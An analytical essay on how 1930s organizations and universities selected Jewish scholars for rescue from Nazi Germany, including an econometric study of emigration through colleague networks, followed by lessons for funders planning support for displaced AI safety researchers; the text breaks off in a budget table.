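The American Academy for Jewish Research, which had brought Guido Kisch to New York, had to choose among far more people than it could support. Its executive committee met with nine New York rabbis on 8 November 1938, the day before the Kristallnacht pogrom began, to discuss expanding its research fellowships. Louis Ginzberg, a founder of the Academy, argued that it was not responsible for Jewish scholars who worked in non-Jewish fields. Most of the others wanted to expand the program as quickly as possible.

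AAJR's *Challenges of the American Visa System* explains how the organization chose scholars. It first listed those who most needed help. It then ranked them by age, marital status and health, because it judged that the US government was most likely to admit young, healthy and unmarried people. This left nineteen scholars who seemed likely to get visas, and the organization selected five of them.

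The committee had first judged candidates by need but ended up judging them by their likelihood of success. That was reasonable if a fellowship for someone without a visa would go unused. Marital status is the least obvious of the three criteria, because a non-quota visa covered a professor's wife and young children. But a family cost more to support, and a consul might think it more likely to become a public charge. One member suggested housing the fellows in seminary dormitories to save money, which would have favored single people even more.

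The Academy's account does not include the names of the five or the number who arrived. It describes the two people the Academy chose immediately after Kristallnacht, neither of whom was an obvious choice under the ranking. Bruno Strauss, a specialist in Jewish philosophy, was 49. He had hidden for two weeks during the pogrom to avoid arrest. In December the Academy voted him $2,000 a year for two years, and he moved to Shreveport, Louisiana, where he had relatives. AAJR's *Bruno Strauss* records that he taught at Centenary College there until he retired in 1964.

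The other was Aron Freimann, a 67-year-old librarian who had built up Europe's largest collection of Jewish books in Frankfurt. The Academy had previously given fellowships only to younger men, but it apparently made an exception for Freimann, who was internationally known and already had close ties to its leaders. AAJR's *Aron Freimann* reports that he and his wife left Germany in April 1939. The Academy paid $1,000 a year, and the Emergency Committee and the New York Public Library provided additional money. As a librarian, Freimann should have failed the State Department's classroom teaching requirement, but he also had a teaching position at Yeshiva College, which may have helped. From 1940 he worked as a research librarian in New York.

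For older scholars without such connections, Ginzberg had proposed small fellowships outside the United States. Samuel Krauss, who was 72 when Germany annexed Austria, moved from Vienna to Cambridge with limited funding from the Academy. Victor Aptowitzer, aged 67, had gone to Jerusalem, where there was no post for him. In March 1939 he accepted $450 a year for two years. AAJR's *Victor Aptowitzer and Samuel Krauss* describes both cases. Four stipends of that size would have cost less than Strauss's salary, and their recipients would not have needed American visas.

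In the two years after Kristallnacht the Academy gave fellowships to nine more people, including Wischnitzer, its first woman fellow. Money remained short, and AAJR's *Accelerating the Program* shows that a scholar's prospects could depend on a few thousand dollars. Samuel Atlas, an expert on medieval rabbinic texts, was in London when his wife offered the Academy $2,000 to sponsor him. He came to New York and later got a post in Cincinnati. In early 1941 a fellowship for the historian Raphael Mahler fell through because the Emergency Committee could not match the Academy's contribution.

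Help came too late for Edmund Stein, an authority on the ancient philosopher Philo. He was in the Warsaw Ghetto in 1941 when the Academy arranged for two New York institutions to fund him jointly, although one could afford only $50. That July, according to AAJR's *Sealed Borders*, the State Department moved all visa decisions to Washington and demanded more paperwork, and the US consulates in Nazi-occupied Europe closed. Stein had funding and a visa but could not leave Warsaw. The Nazis murdered him at Majdanek in November 1943.

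### The University of Toronto

Toronto was Canada's largest university, with about 500 teaching staff, but it made only twenty to thirty appointments a year. Cody, its president, received hundreds of letters from people looking for work, including Canadians who wanted a better job or a milder climate and people trying to leave Germany or Austria. One letter was about Karl Bloch, a scholar of Romance languages who had lost his place at the University of Vienna and was in exile in London. His cousin in Canada told Cody that Bloch would work for nothing, at any rank, and that the whole family's fate depended on the decision, but Toronto did not hire him.

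Stortz identified twenty refugees whom the university hired between 1935 and 1945, at least 7 percent of its appointments. One, the physicist Leopold Infeld, had left Poland because of antisemitism there, not to escape the Nazis. Three-quarters of the twenty came before the war, and only one was a woman. The university held no open competition for posts. A department head or another influential person suggested a name, and Cody usually decided alone. He could therefore hire refugees without attracting attention, but an applicant without a sponsor had little chance.

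In the spring of 1939 a group of professors led by the university librarian, William Stewart Wallace, founded the Canadian Society for the Protection of Science and Learning, modeled on the Council in London. Its members wanted to help refugees, but they also wanted specialists whom Canada lacked, which gave them a reason to turn many people down. A draft of the society's rules proposed to select for ability, age and "suitability for fitting into the new environment". One founder, the zoologist J. R. Dymond, warned the day after the launch that selection would have to be rigid because the society could do little about the problem as a whole.

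When the war began, Wallace asked the subscribers whether the society should go on raising money and looking for candidates. Of the replies that survive, 36 were in favor and 54 were against. Cody, who had given $100 to start the society, was against. In 1940 a chemist sent what he called his last payment, explaining that the catastrophes facing millions now dwarfed the injustice to a few scholars.

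The immigration authorities were also a serious obstacle. Frederick Blair, the director of the Immigration Branch, at first offered to have selected refugees admitted by special order, but he insisted on knowing each applicant's "racial origin". He objected to admitting Leopold Kohr because Kohr's relatives, who were in danger in Germany, would apply next, and because Kohr's siblings were doctors, whom the Canadian medical profession would oppose.

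The society helped five scholars but supported only one for long, the Austrian economic historian Karl Helleiner. It gave a second scholar a small allowance and mainly handled paperwork for the other three. Helleiner was a Roman Catholic whose wife came from a Jewish family. He stayed at Toronto for the rest of his career. According to Stortz, the economic historian Harold Innis thought that humanitarian appointments would override the department's needs, and he kept Helleiner from promotion until 1952.

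By 1941 the society had raised about $6,600, enough to pay one scholar $2,500 a year for just over two and a half years. In 1943 Wallace decided to return the remaining money to the subscribers.

### Scarce posts and the fear of a backlash

The main reasons universities and rescuers gave for not taking more scholars were that there were too few posts and that hiring many Jewish refugees would make antisemitism worse.

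Academic jobs were in real shortage. Many American professors were already out of work, and a university with twenty vacancies could not hire hundreds of applicants. Norman Shaw, a physicist at McGill University in Montreal, knew of able Canadian physicists without permanent jobs and observed that the Jews among them were having particular difficulty.

The shortage of posts explains much of the total number of refusals, but much less about who was refused. It cannot explain why Hamilton College would fill a post only with an "Aryan", why a department would refuse a second Jew, or why mathematicians did so much better than historians in the same depressed market. Most of the historically Black colleges of the American South had much less money than Harvard or Dartmouth, yet they hired refugees. History News Network's *Jewish Refugee Scholars at Black Colleges* cites a count of 53 European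 Jews who taught at these colleges, of which there were 114. One was Viktor Lowenfeld, who left Vienna in 1939, joined Hampton as a professor of psychology and founded its art department. These colleges needed teachers, and in a segregated country many white American academics would presumably not have considered working there, so some openings did not involve displacing anyone. Still, 53 posts were few for thousands of applicants.

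The fear of a backlash was sometimes sincere. In November 1938 the physicist Arthur Compton wrote that bringing more Jews into the country could "promote serious antagonisms", but he did so in a letter urging someone to hire Bruno Rossi, an Italian Jewish expert on cosmic rays. He thought that wasting Rossi's abilities would be worse. An official in Ottawa used the same fear to argue for caution, which would have kept Jews out of universities as effectively as antisemitism itself. The official told the Toronto society that "Semitizing our institutions" might turn latent antisemitism into something nobody could control.

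People who helped refugees did get complaints. A New York physician attacked the Columbia law professor Joseph Chamberlain in a letter to the university's president. Riesman, who did not have tenure, heard that his refugee work was taking too much time and exposing him to criticism that the law school could not risk. He later became a Harvard professor and a famous sociologist. The astronomer Harlow Shapley made a nuisance of himself at Harvard for years but kept his post at the observatory. Leff thinks the anthropologist Franz Boas suffered more for helping refugees, because Columbia cut his pay and took away his office when he retired in 1936. But Boas was 77 by then, and he blamed his treatment on his public criticism of the university.

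Leff thinks an American professor who argued for hiring a refugee risked "a couple of angry letters". This is about right for the American cases, though an untenured lecturer in 1939 could not have dismissed the risk as easily as Leff could in 2020. In Canada the political risk was greater once the war had begun. Wallace told one of the society's scholars in June 1940 that it would be hard to bring over anyone else, because members of parliament were attacking the government for letting in too many Germans.

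## A study of who escaped among 1,370 dismissed academics

The letters Leff studied show how universities turned people away. The best evidence on how many dismissed scholars still got out of Germany comes from Becker and colleagues, four economists who traced nearly every academic of Jewish descent in the country. They also measured how much it helped to have worked with someone who had already left.

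### The census

Becker and colleagues took 1,129 of their 1,370 names from the 1936 list and its update, and the other 241 from histories of single universities and subjects. They reconstructed each career year by year from sources such as shipping lists, naturalization records, obituaries and patents. Some people were hard to follow, such as Alfred Sklower, a marine biologist from Königsberg who became chairman of a fishing company in Haifa and qualified there as a doctor in 1944. He published a paper on fish farming from Northern Rhodesia in 1951 and died in London in 1960. For 1,327 people, or 97 percent, the economists found a location for every date they needed. The average age in 1933 was 44. Only 4 percent were women and 6 percent had worked abroad.

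The study counts two academics as having a tie if they worked in the same subject and the same city at some point between January 1929 and January 1933, because nobody could reconstruct the friendships of 1,327 people. The economists ended the period there to avoid counting contacts that people made in order to escape. By 1 January 1935, 52 percent of the academics had left Germany. The study calls them early émigrés, and the average academic had ties to 11 of them. The measure is crude because it counts colleagues who disliked each other and misses close friends in other cities.

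### Richard Courant

The study's main example is Richard Courant, whom the Nazis put on leave from Göttingen in 1933. He spent a year in Cambridge and then moved to New York University. He received letters asking for help "by the dozens", although his own position was still insecure. Literary Hub compares professors such as Phoebus Levene to "one-man placement agencies", and Courant played a similar role in mathematics.

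Becker and colleagues found documents showing that Courant helped eight mathematicians. He got Fritz John, his former assistant, a temporary place at Cambridge by recommending him "in the strongest possible way". Later, John's grant from the Council was about to run out, and he and his sick wife would have been left almost destitute. Courant had advised the Council against sending John to America yet, but he then helped John get a post at the University of Kentucky and later brought him to New York. Courant also met Emil Artin's family at the pier when they arrived. He wrote so many letters for Kurt Friedrichs that another mathematician worried Courant might endanger his own job.

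Courant could also tell people abroad things missing from a list of publications. When a Rockefeller officer in Paris asked about Gábor Szegö of Königsberg, Courant called him an excellent lecturer and named the mathematicians he ranked above and below Szegö.

Felix Hausdorff, one of the founders of topology, was in his sixties when the Nazis took power. According to Becker and colleagues, he asked Courant for a research fellowship so he could emigrate to the United States, but Courant could not find one. In 1942, facing deportation, Hausdorff killed himself.

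### How the study separates cause from coincidence

Academics with colleagues who had emigrated early escaped more often. Of the 58 mathematicians with at least one such colleague, 83 percent had emigrated by 1945, compared with half of the ten who had none. This difference alone proves little, because a mathematician in great demand might have worked in several departments and so had both more colleagues and more offers from abroad.

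Becker and colleagues therefore controlled for the subject and cities in which each person had worked since 1929, which in effect compares people from the same department. Their ties still differed because staff came and went. Stefan Cohn-Vossen, for example, left Göttingen for Cologne in 1930 and later became an early émigré. Mathematicians who had joined Göttingen before he left had one more early-émigré tie than those who came afterwards. The controls also include age, rank, family, languages, birthplace and work abroad. In simplified form, the equation is:

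Chance of emigrating by 1939 = a + b × (early-émigré colleagues ÷ 10) + c × (own early emigration) + controls

The number b is what the study is after, the change in a person's chances for every ten additional ties.

However, the colleagues chose to leave, and whatever made them leave may also have affected the person they left behind. The exemptions in the Civil Service Law offered a way around this problem. Whether a professor lost his post in 1933 or kept it until 1935 often depended on whether he had faced enemy fire in the First World War, which should not have affected a colleague's prospects abroad. But it strongly affected when the professor himself left. Becker et al. found that academics dismissed early were about 40 percentage points more likely than the others to have emigrated by January 1935.

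To make the estimate, the economists first used the number of a person's colleagues dismissed in 1933 and 1934 to predict how many of them left early. Each additional dismissal predicted about 0.6 more early émigrés. They then measured how a person's chance of emigrating changed with the predicted number instead of the actual one, a method called instrumental variables. They treated a person's own early emigration the same way, predicting it from the date of his dismissal. They counted people who resigned when they could have stayed, such as James Franck, as late dismissals because they had chosen to go.

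This works only if, after controls, early dismissals among a person's colleagues were unrelated to that person's own prospects. The dismissals must also have affected the person's chances only by sending more colleagues abroad.

The first condition looks reasonable. People with many early dismissals in their networks were similar to the rest in age, reputation, languages and foreign experience. The economists also built 1,000 false networks by keeping each person's real moves between cities but assigning them a different subject, so a physicist might become an art historian. None of the false networks produced an effect as large as the real network did.

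The second condition is harder to check. Seeing ten colleagues lose their posts might have frightened someone into leaving, even if none of the ten helped. Becker and colleagues reply that everyone knew about the law and that newspapers printed lists of the suspended. This is only partly convincing, since seeing a colleague dismissed could be more frightening than reading about it. But fear alone would not explain why people tended to follow their colleagues to particular countries.

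### What ten more ties did

Having ten more colleagues who had emigrated early raised an academic's chance of having emigrated by 1939 by 5 percentage points, with a margin of error from roughly 2 to 8 points. An academic with 14 more such ties than average, which is one standard deviation, had a chance about 7 points higher. The effect was the same size in 1945. The simpler estimate without the instrument was 5.3 points, so the suspected bias was small.

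This estimate is for each additional ten ties, or half a point per colleague. In a summary for general readers, Becker and Mukand describe it as the effect of having "ten or more ties", which makes ten sound like a threshold. For the average academic, who had 11 ties, the effect comes to less than 6 points, so networks explain only a small part of why so many got out.

Other advantages mattered at least as much. Academics who had worked abroad were about 6 percentage points more likely to emigrate, and those born abroad about 9 points. The top tenth of each subject by reputation, measured by entries in biographical reference works before 1933, were 11.5 points more likely to emigrate than the bottom half. The number of papers an academic had published made no clear difference.

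The effect of ties was much larger in some groups than in others.

| Ties or academics | Rise in the chance of emigrating by 1939 for ten more ties |
|---|---|
| All academics | 5.0 points |
| Academics still in Germany in January 1935 | 13.7 points |
| Ties to colleagues of January 1933 | 9.7 points |
| Ties to earlier colleagues | 5.0 points |
| Natural sciences and medicine | 3.5 points |
| Social sciences and humanities | 14.8 points |

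The second row is probably the most useful for understanding rescue, because it concerns people who still needed to get out. Ties made almost no difference for academics who had already left by January 1935. Someone who had just arrived in London or New York could not yet help much, but could do more after a year or two. The economists do not treat this as their main result, because leaving early was itself a choice.

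Recent ties counted for about twice as much as older ones, even though many of the older ties had ended only a year or two before. The difference narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. It may be because recent colleagues knew what someone was working on, or because émigrés could help only a few people and started with those they had seen most recently.

Becker and colleagues explain the difference between fields by how easily a stranger could judge someone's work. Scientists' work was easier to judge from abroad, because foreign universities subscribed to German scientific journals and American doctoral students in the sciences had to read German. A historian's reputation was more local and might rest on one long book, so a former colleague's opinion mattered more. Two other results support this explanation. Ties mattered far more in subjects where people published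 long works and did so rarely, such as history, economics and mathematics, than in subjects such as physics and medicine. Ties mattered no more for older scholars than for younger ones, or for obscure scholars than for well-known ones, and an employer could see both age and prominence from a CV.

Another possible explanation is that scientists and doctors had roughly twice as many ties to early émigrés as other academics, judging by the averages in the study's appendix. If the first few contacts helped the most, ten more would have made less difference to someone who already had many.

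Ties also affected where people went. Having ten more colleagues in Britain or the United States raised the chance of going to one of those countries by 43 percentage points and lowered the chance of going anywhere else by 30, a net gain of about 13 points in the chance of emigrating. For ten more colleagues in other countries, the net change was about minus 2 points. So contacts in Istanbul or Paris seem to have changed people's destinations without getting more of them out of Germany. These estimates do not use the instrument, and the net figures are rough.

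Two academics in the same subject who had been colleagues in Germany had a 5 percent chance of working in the same foreign city at some point between 1934 and 1945, compared with 0.3 percent for two who had not been colleagues.

Every ten relatives who had left early raised an academic's chance of escape by about 4 percentage points, almost as much as ten colleagues did, but the average academic had fewer than one such relative. Family ties were inferred only from shared surnames. Other Jewish emigrants from the same city made no measurable difference.

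### What happened to the 1,327

Of the academics, 74 percent had emigrated by January 1939 and 81 percent by January 1945. The Nazis murdered about 6 percent, or roughly 80 people. This figure includes suicides such as that of Arthur Nicolaier, who discovered the bacterium that causes tetanus and killed himself in 1942 when the Nazis were about to deport him. It also includes 15 people who survived the camps. One of them, the historian Ernst Perels, died a few days after the German surrender.

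About 13 percent neither emigrated nor fell victim to the Nazis in this sense. Most had died of other causes. A few lived through the war in Germany, generally because they had no more than two Jewish grandparents and the Nuremberg Laws did not directly target them.

Becker and colleagues write that 94 percent "escaped the Holocaust". The arithmetic is right, but the phrase overstates how many escaped, because the figure includes people who died in Germany before the deportations and some whose deaths persecution may have hastened.

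Academics did much better than German Jews in general, of whom 31 percent had emigrated by 1939 and 51 percent by 1945. The comparison slightly overstates the academics' advantage because the census includes people with only one Jewish grandparent. From 1935 the law no longer treated them as Jews, so they had less reason to leave and were in less danger if they stayed.

About two-thirds of the emigrants were in the United States (473) or Britain (246) in January 1945. Palestine had 67, Switzerland 46, Turkey 36, Sweden 27 and Canada 8. More than a quarter of those who went to Britain in the first two years ended up in the United States.

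Most of the scholars who emigrated had left by January 1939. Nearly 350 of the 1,327 had not, though some of them were already dead. Only about 90 of them, or roughly a quarter, emigrated later, which raised the overall share by 7 points to 81 percent. Scholars still in Germany at the start of 1939 therefore had a much lower chance of getting out than the overall figure suggests, and most of the 80 or so whom the Nazis murdered were presumably among those who had not left by then.

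### How 81 percent fits with 335 out of 6,000

These figures seem to contradict the record in New York, where the Emergency Committee received appeals from some 6,000 people and supported 335. A reader could conclude from the census alone that dismissed academics were fairly safe, or from Leff alone that hardly any escaped.

The people in the census and the Committee's 6,000 overlap only slightly. Everyone in the census held an academic post in Germany in January 1933. The Committee's 6,000 came from all over Nazi-controlled Europe and included professionals who had never taught at a university. Marc Bloch, Edmund Stein and Victor Egon Fleischmann are not in the census because none of them worked in Germany. Scholars in Vienna, Prague and Warsaw came under Nazi rule later and had less time to escape. Nobody has published survival rates for them that are comparable to the German ones.

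The Committee's figure also counts only its own grants, almost always to American institutions, while the census counts anyone who got out of Germany, to any country and by any means. Of the Committee's 335 grantees, 239 were from Germany. Even if all 239 were in the census and lived to 1945 in America, they would make up only about half of the 473 academics there, so the rest must have come without one of its grants. Some had money from the Rockefeller Foundation, and others had relatives, savings or a job they had found themselves. A refusal from the Committee was therefore far from certain to lead to death, at least for a German academic who applied early.

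The headline figures show how many academics left Germany, but not how many resumed their careers. Sklower and Courant both count as emigrants, and so would a physicist cleaning houses in London. Women may have emigrated more often than men and still lost more of their careers. Those in the census were about 10 percentage points more likely than comparable men to have emigrated by 1945, though there were only 48 of them and the estimate is imprecise. However, the Committee supported very few women scientists, and many women scholars entered the United States as domestic servants.

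The pattern is similar among the junior ranks. About 67 percent of academics ranked Privatdozent or higher had emigrated by 1939. Given the overall rate of 74 percent, about 91 percent of assistants and other junior staff must have emigrated. The committees were least willing to help these junior staff, but they were younger, had less to leave behind and could more easily take other work. The 91 percent figure may be too high, because the main source was a list of people looking for academic posts abroad, and an assistant who took a job in a German factory could have gone unrecorded.

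### The effect of the rescue organizations

The study does not measure what the Council, the Emergency Committee or the Rockefeller Foundation achieved, because its equations do not include data on who applied to them, who got a grant or who was refused.

Colleagues and rescue organizations often worked together, so the effect of colleagues does not show that the organizations were unnecessary. In April 1934 Walter Adams of the Council asked Courant for a reference for Erich Rothe, a mathematician from Breslau. Courant also approached the Emergency Committee about Ernst Hellinger. If a former colleague's letter persuaded a committee to pay a salary, the study would attribute the escape to the tie between colleagues, even though the letter might have achieved nothing without the committee.

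The Emergency Committee supported 239 people from Germany and the Rockefeller Foundation 191. They often funded the same person, so together they supported at most 430, while nearly 1,080 academics in the census emigrated. Many grant recipients had already left Germany when the grant came, so the money probably helped their careers more than their escape. These figures exclude the Council's grants, as well as the introductions and visa work that all these organizations did without paying a salary.

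No later study seems to have measured the organizations' own effect. The closest is *The Refugees Dilemma*, in which Buggle and colleagues modelled the emigration of German Jews in general. They estimated that Jewish emigration from Germany would have been 28 percent higher if receiving countries had removed their restrictions on refugees' work after the Nuremberg Laws. This estimate comes from a simulation and concerns government policy, not private grants, but it suggests that work restrictions, which no committee could lift, kept a large number of people from leaving.

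A direct test would compare scholars who received grants with similar scholars whom the same organization refused. Much of the material for this exists. The Emergency Committee's archive has files on both groups, and Grüttner's short biographies, in De Gruyter Brill's *Vertreibungen aus den deutschen Universitäten im Nationalsozialismus* (2024), record each person's rank, subject and religion. A researcher could match the files to the census to see how the refused scholars fared. The comparison would need care because the committees deliberately chose people who were likely to succeed anyway.

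## What this offers funders planning for displaced AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, for instance by testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon or would evade human control. They work for AI companies, government institutes, universities and nonprofits. Since 2025 a few have lost posts in the United States, and foreign researchers have faced new legal obstacles to working there. The dismissals of 1933 were on a far larger scale, but a funder preparing for something worse would have to decide whom to pay, how much and for how long, as the rescue organizations did.

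### Job losses, visas and grant cuts since 2025

The US government tests AI models through a small center in the Commerce Department, originally called the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the center's parent agency was about to fire all its probationary staff, which would gut the institute. But in March Axios (2025) confirmed a much smaller cut of 73 people. Of these, 42 worked in the agency's semiconductor offices and none were technical staff, so the cut probably removed few safety researchers, if any.

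The center has been unstable since then. In April 2026 it lost a new director, Collin Burns, within days. Burns had done research at two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, cites a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed on realizing that he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in open conflict. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's milder account, that it chose someone else while Burns was still being onboarded. If the Post is right, this is the closest recent case to a political dismissal. The next director resigned after a few months. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center still had no permanent head in November and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million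 a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

On 12 June 2026 the government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for all its customers, and Fortune (2026) reported that access returned about two weeks later. There is no sign that anyone lost a job over the order. But for those two weeks, a foreign researcher with a post, a salary and a valid visa could still have no legal access to the models they studied. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to go home. The order probably didn't last long enough to test this.

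Many foreign researchers at American companies have H-1B visas, which are temporary and require an employer to sponsor them. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions. The American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy* explains that officials later limited the fee to people outside the United States, so a foreign student already in the country could still switch to an H-1B without paying it. Courts disagreed about whether the fee was legal, and the government has suspended it while the cases continue. But in August 2026 the government proposed another fee, of $103,265, for every petition that counts towards the yearly H-1B cap. Universities and many nonprofit research organizations are exempt from the cap, so companies would pay most of the new fee.

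In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak had been told that the problem was his communication with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in. A rescue fund would need a policy on such cases in advance, because paying the researchers could look like taking their side against a company that might host or employ others.

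It is unclear whether any AI safety researchers have lost their jobs because of grant cuts. Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026) describes reduced hiring and abandoned projects across American science since January 2025. No similar account seems to exist for AI safety, much of which depends on companies and private donors anyway.

### Relocation offers and funders' plans

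No funder seems to have published a plan for AI safety researchers who lose their jobs or have to leave their country. There are broader offers of support, several of them British.

The *Turing AI Global Fellowships* from UKRI, Britain's public research funder, offer up to five AI researchers as much as £4.5 million each to move to the UK and build a team. Hosts had to register by January 2026, so the fellowships can't help anyone who loses a post now. The government also has a £54 million Global Talent Fund for up to 80 scientists in all fields, according to Times Higher Education's *Talent race ‘wide open’, say US researchers heading to UK*. When Times Higher Education published *UK to reimburse visa fees for AI and quantum researchers*, the government had announced eight recruits under the fund, including two computer scientists.

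The Institute of International Education, which Stephen Duggan once directed, still runs a Scholar Rescue Fund for researchers in personal danger. The institute announced new fellowships in 2026, but they are for threatened scholars in general.

These schemes could help some AI safety researchers, but none reserves places for people in the field. The British ones are designed to attract talent, so having just been dismissed gives an applicant no particular advantage.

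### Where the comparison fails

AI safety researchers do not face mass murder, and one whom every fund turns down will most likely take another job. A funder can therefore choose people for the value of their work with a clearer conscience than Joseph Willits could in May 1942. The exception is a researcher who would have to return to a country that persecutes them, and who therefore still needs rescue in the sense that the scholars displaced from Nazi Germany did.

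Many AI safety researchers work for companies. Those who leave well-paid jobs may have savings and offers to build AI products, so leaving is more likely to set back their research than to reduce their income. They also can't take a company's unpublished work with them. To set a budget, a funder would need to know how many safety researchers work for companies and how many are early in their careers, but nobody seems to have published either number.

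AI safety researchers are often young, with short publication records, whereas the average dismissed academic in the German census was 44. The committees of the 1930s mostly turned junior people away, so their files contain little guidance on how to choose among them.

Equipment is a more practical difference. Richard Courant could do mathematics in New York with a library and some colleagues. The physicist Arthur von Hippel had a salary in Istanbul but left after he lost his apparatus. Some AI safety work is like Courant's, but much of it requires a lot of computing power or access to the inner workings of models that only a few companies own. A funder would need a separate budget for computing and an agreement with a company on access. The order of June 2026 shows that a government can override such an agreement overnight.

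### Paying hosts or paying people

The Emergency Committee's institution-first rule had an advantage that still matters, because a job can bring the right to work in a country. Someone on an H-1B visa who loses a job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. A new job with a sponsor would let them stay, while a cash grant would only pay their rent for those 60 days.

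The rule's weakness also remains. Britain's Turing fellowships require a host that already has at least £25 million in active AI research funding, which rules out small safety nonprofits, and each host may nominate only two candidates. The UK government says host organizations also select the researchers for the Global Talent Fund. A researcher who doesn't know anyone at these organizations would be in much the same position as someone who wrote to New York in 1935 without an American sponsor.

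A standing host could solve part of this. The New School served as one in the Rockefeller Foundation's emergency program. An AI safety funder could make a similar arrangement in advance with one visa-sponsoring institution in each of two or three countries. The risk is that researchers get stuck at these hosts, as many scholars did at the New School.

Giving cash directly makes more sense for researchers whose right to stay in the country is secure. They may only need time to finish a project and look for a new post, and they can start looking the day they lose their old one.

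### Half or full salary

The Rockefeller Foundation's rule of paying only half of a scholar's salary let it support more scholars with the same money and showed that a host was serious, but in 1937 the rule left part of the fund unspent.

Matching has an additional problem in AI safety. A small nonprofit may depend entirely on grants, perhaps from the same funder, in which case its half of the salary is also the funder's money and isn't evidence that it wants the researcher. Felix Bernstein's post at Columbia had a milder version of this problem. A strict half-salary rule would also move people towards large companies and rich universities, which can match easily and need help least.

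Varying the share by host would be fairer. For example, in the first year the fund could pay the whole salary at a small nonprofit and half at a large university, then reduce its share at both each year. The fund should also ask where the host's share comes from.

### A register before the crisis

Philipp Schwartz's card index was ready when Turkey needed professors, but the printed list of 1936 probably came too late to help with most of the placements made by the end of that year. This is weak evidence for making the register early, but it costs very little compared with salaries.

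A questionnaire for displaced AI safety researchers should record their citizenship, when their visas expire, who would need to move with them, and what computing and model access their work requires. The Council's questionnaire already asked about family and preferred country.

If a register of researchers leaked, an employer or a hostile government would learn who is thinking of leaving. Joining should therefore be voluntary, and the fund should hold as little information as it can. The fund could also keep a register of hosts, which would be much less sensitive and perhaps more useful. Each host could state in advance how many people it could take, in which fields, and how fast it could sponsor a visa.

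### Quick small grants or long posts

American foundations have recently tried both. After the National Science Foundation canceled many research grants in 2025, the Spencer Foundation and its partners offered scholars $25,000 each for immediate needs, with priority for those early in their careers, according to LSU's *The Spencer Foundation creates Rapid Response Bridge Funding Program* (2025). The W. M. Keck Foundation gave two-year grants to 75 pairs of faculty members and doctoral students in California, according to its *WMKF Bridge Funding Initiative*. An article in Stanford Social Innovation Review argues for emergency grants of at least $100,000. Funders unwilling to spend that much could consider recoverable grants, which are roughly interest-free loans that the recipient repays if the delayed federal money arrives.

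Which is better depends on how long the loss will last. Both the order against Anthropic's models and the H-1B fee have so far turned out to be temporary, and a few months' money would have supported most people through a gap like that. A small grant is much less useful when the loss is permanent, as Fritz Schulz's long wait for a visa showed.

Speed sometimes matters more than the amount of money, as Alexander Makinsky found in Lisbon. A fund could let one officer spend up to $10,000 per person on flights, lawyers and deposits without committee approval. Some of that money would be wasted, but checking every payment first would make the fund too slow for the most urgent cases.

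### Moving people alone or in groups

The Istanbul appointments show that one willing host can hire dozens of people within months. AI safety researchers often work in teams and share code and computing, so keeping a group together might save more of the research than placing its members one by one. The British government's AI institute, which has a budget of about $80 million a year, is an obvious candidate to host a group, although government posts often have nationality or security rules.

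A group placed with a single host also depends on that host's politics and budget, as the professors in Istanbul did. If there were enough researchers, two groups in different countries would be safer. The host should also add posts instead of dismissing local researchers to make room, which is what the Turkish government did. A fund that helped a government replace its local researchers would have trouble finding a second host.

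### Fame or promise

The Council and the Rockefeller Foundation mostly chose people with established reputations, though a grant probably mattered more to someone like Charlotte Kellner.

Current offers still tend to favor famous researchers. The Turing fellowships are for "exceptional, world-class" researchers, and five at the maximum award would cost £22.5 million. The Global Talent Fund will spend £675,000 per scientist if it reaches its target of 80, so at that rate the same money would fund about 33 scientists. The schemes differ in that a Turing fellow builds a whole team, but a funder worried about losing young researchers would do better to copy the Global Talent Fund.

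Promise is harder to judge. There is no good evidence from the 1930s on whether a committee can recognize it, because nobody has tracked how the junior scholars rejected by the committees did later. Publication counts are unlikely to help much with people who have two or three papers. A code sample, a short research plan or a paid trial project would show more. A trial would suit people who have spent years on confidential work for a company and have little they can show.

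### Families and visas

A fund has to plan for the whole family, as the cases of Fritz Pringsheim and Marc Bloch showed. The Council paid married scholars over a third more than single ones, which would be a sensible starting point for grants to anyone with dependents.

Visas are a large cost too. Lewis Silkin (2026), a British law firm, puts the cost of a UK visa at £3,000 to £14,000 per person. At those rates, a family of four would pay £12,000 to £56,000, excluding travel. The British government has said it will reimburse visa fees for AI and quantum researchers. It also promises a decision within one working day for people hired by companies that its Sovereign AI fund has backed. A researcher going to a university or nonprofit would not get that promise.

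Rules about timing could cause researchers unexpected problems, as the two-year teaching rule in section 4(d) did for displaced scholars. The Turing fellowships exclude anyone who has lived in the UK in the previous two years, so a researcher who lost a job in California and went straight to London to look for work would be ineligible. With the $100,000 H-1B fee, the risk lay in leaving the United States, since someone who left and then applied to come back could owe it, while someone who stayed might not. A few hours with an immigration lawyer before anyone resigns or travels might be the cheapest help a fund could offer.

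### When the grant ends

The Emergency Committee could only hope that hosts would keep scholars after their honorary chairs ended. A fund could require the host to decide, at least six months before the grant ends, whether to keep the researcher. If the host decides not to, the fund would pay for the search for another post, much as the Rockefeller Foundation did in 1941.

The funder also needs to decide when its program should start and stop. The Rockefeller Foundation closed its fund at the end of 1939 and was planning another one six months later. Written triggers would help. For example, the program could start if a rule bars foreign nationals from advanced models for more than two months. Triggers would not cover every case, but staff could act on them without weeks of meetings about whether the situation was serious enough.

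### A budget of $6 million for 120 applicants

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a fund has $6 million, 120 AI safety researchers apply, and each would earn $150,000 a year. The fund could pay each grantee a full salary for two years, half a salary for two years if a host pays the rest, or a bridging grant of four months' salary.

| Rule | Cost to the fund per person | People helped | People refused | Months of salary in total |
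|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full salary for two years | $300,000 | 20 | 100 | 480 |
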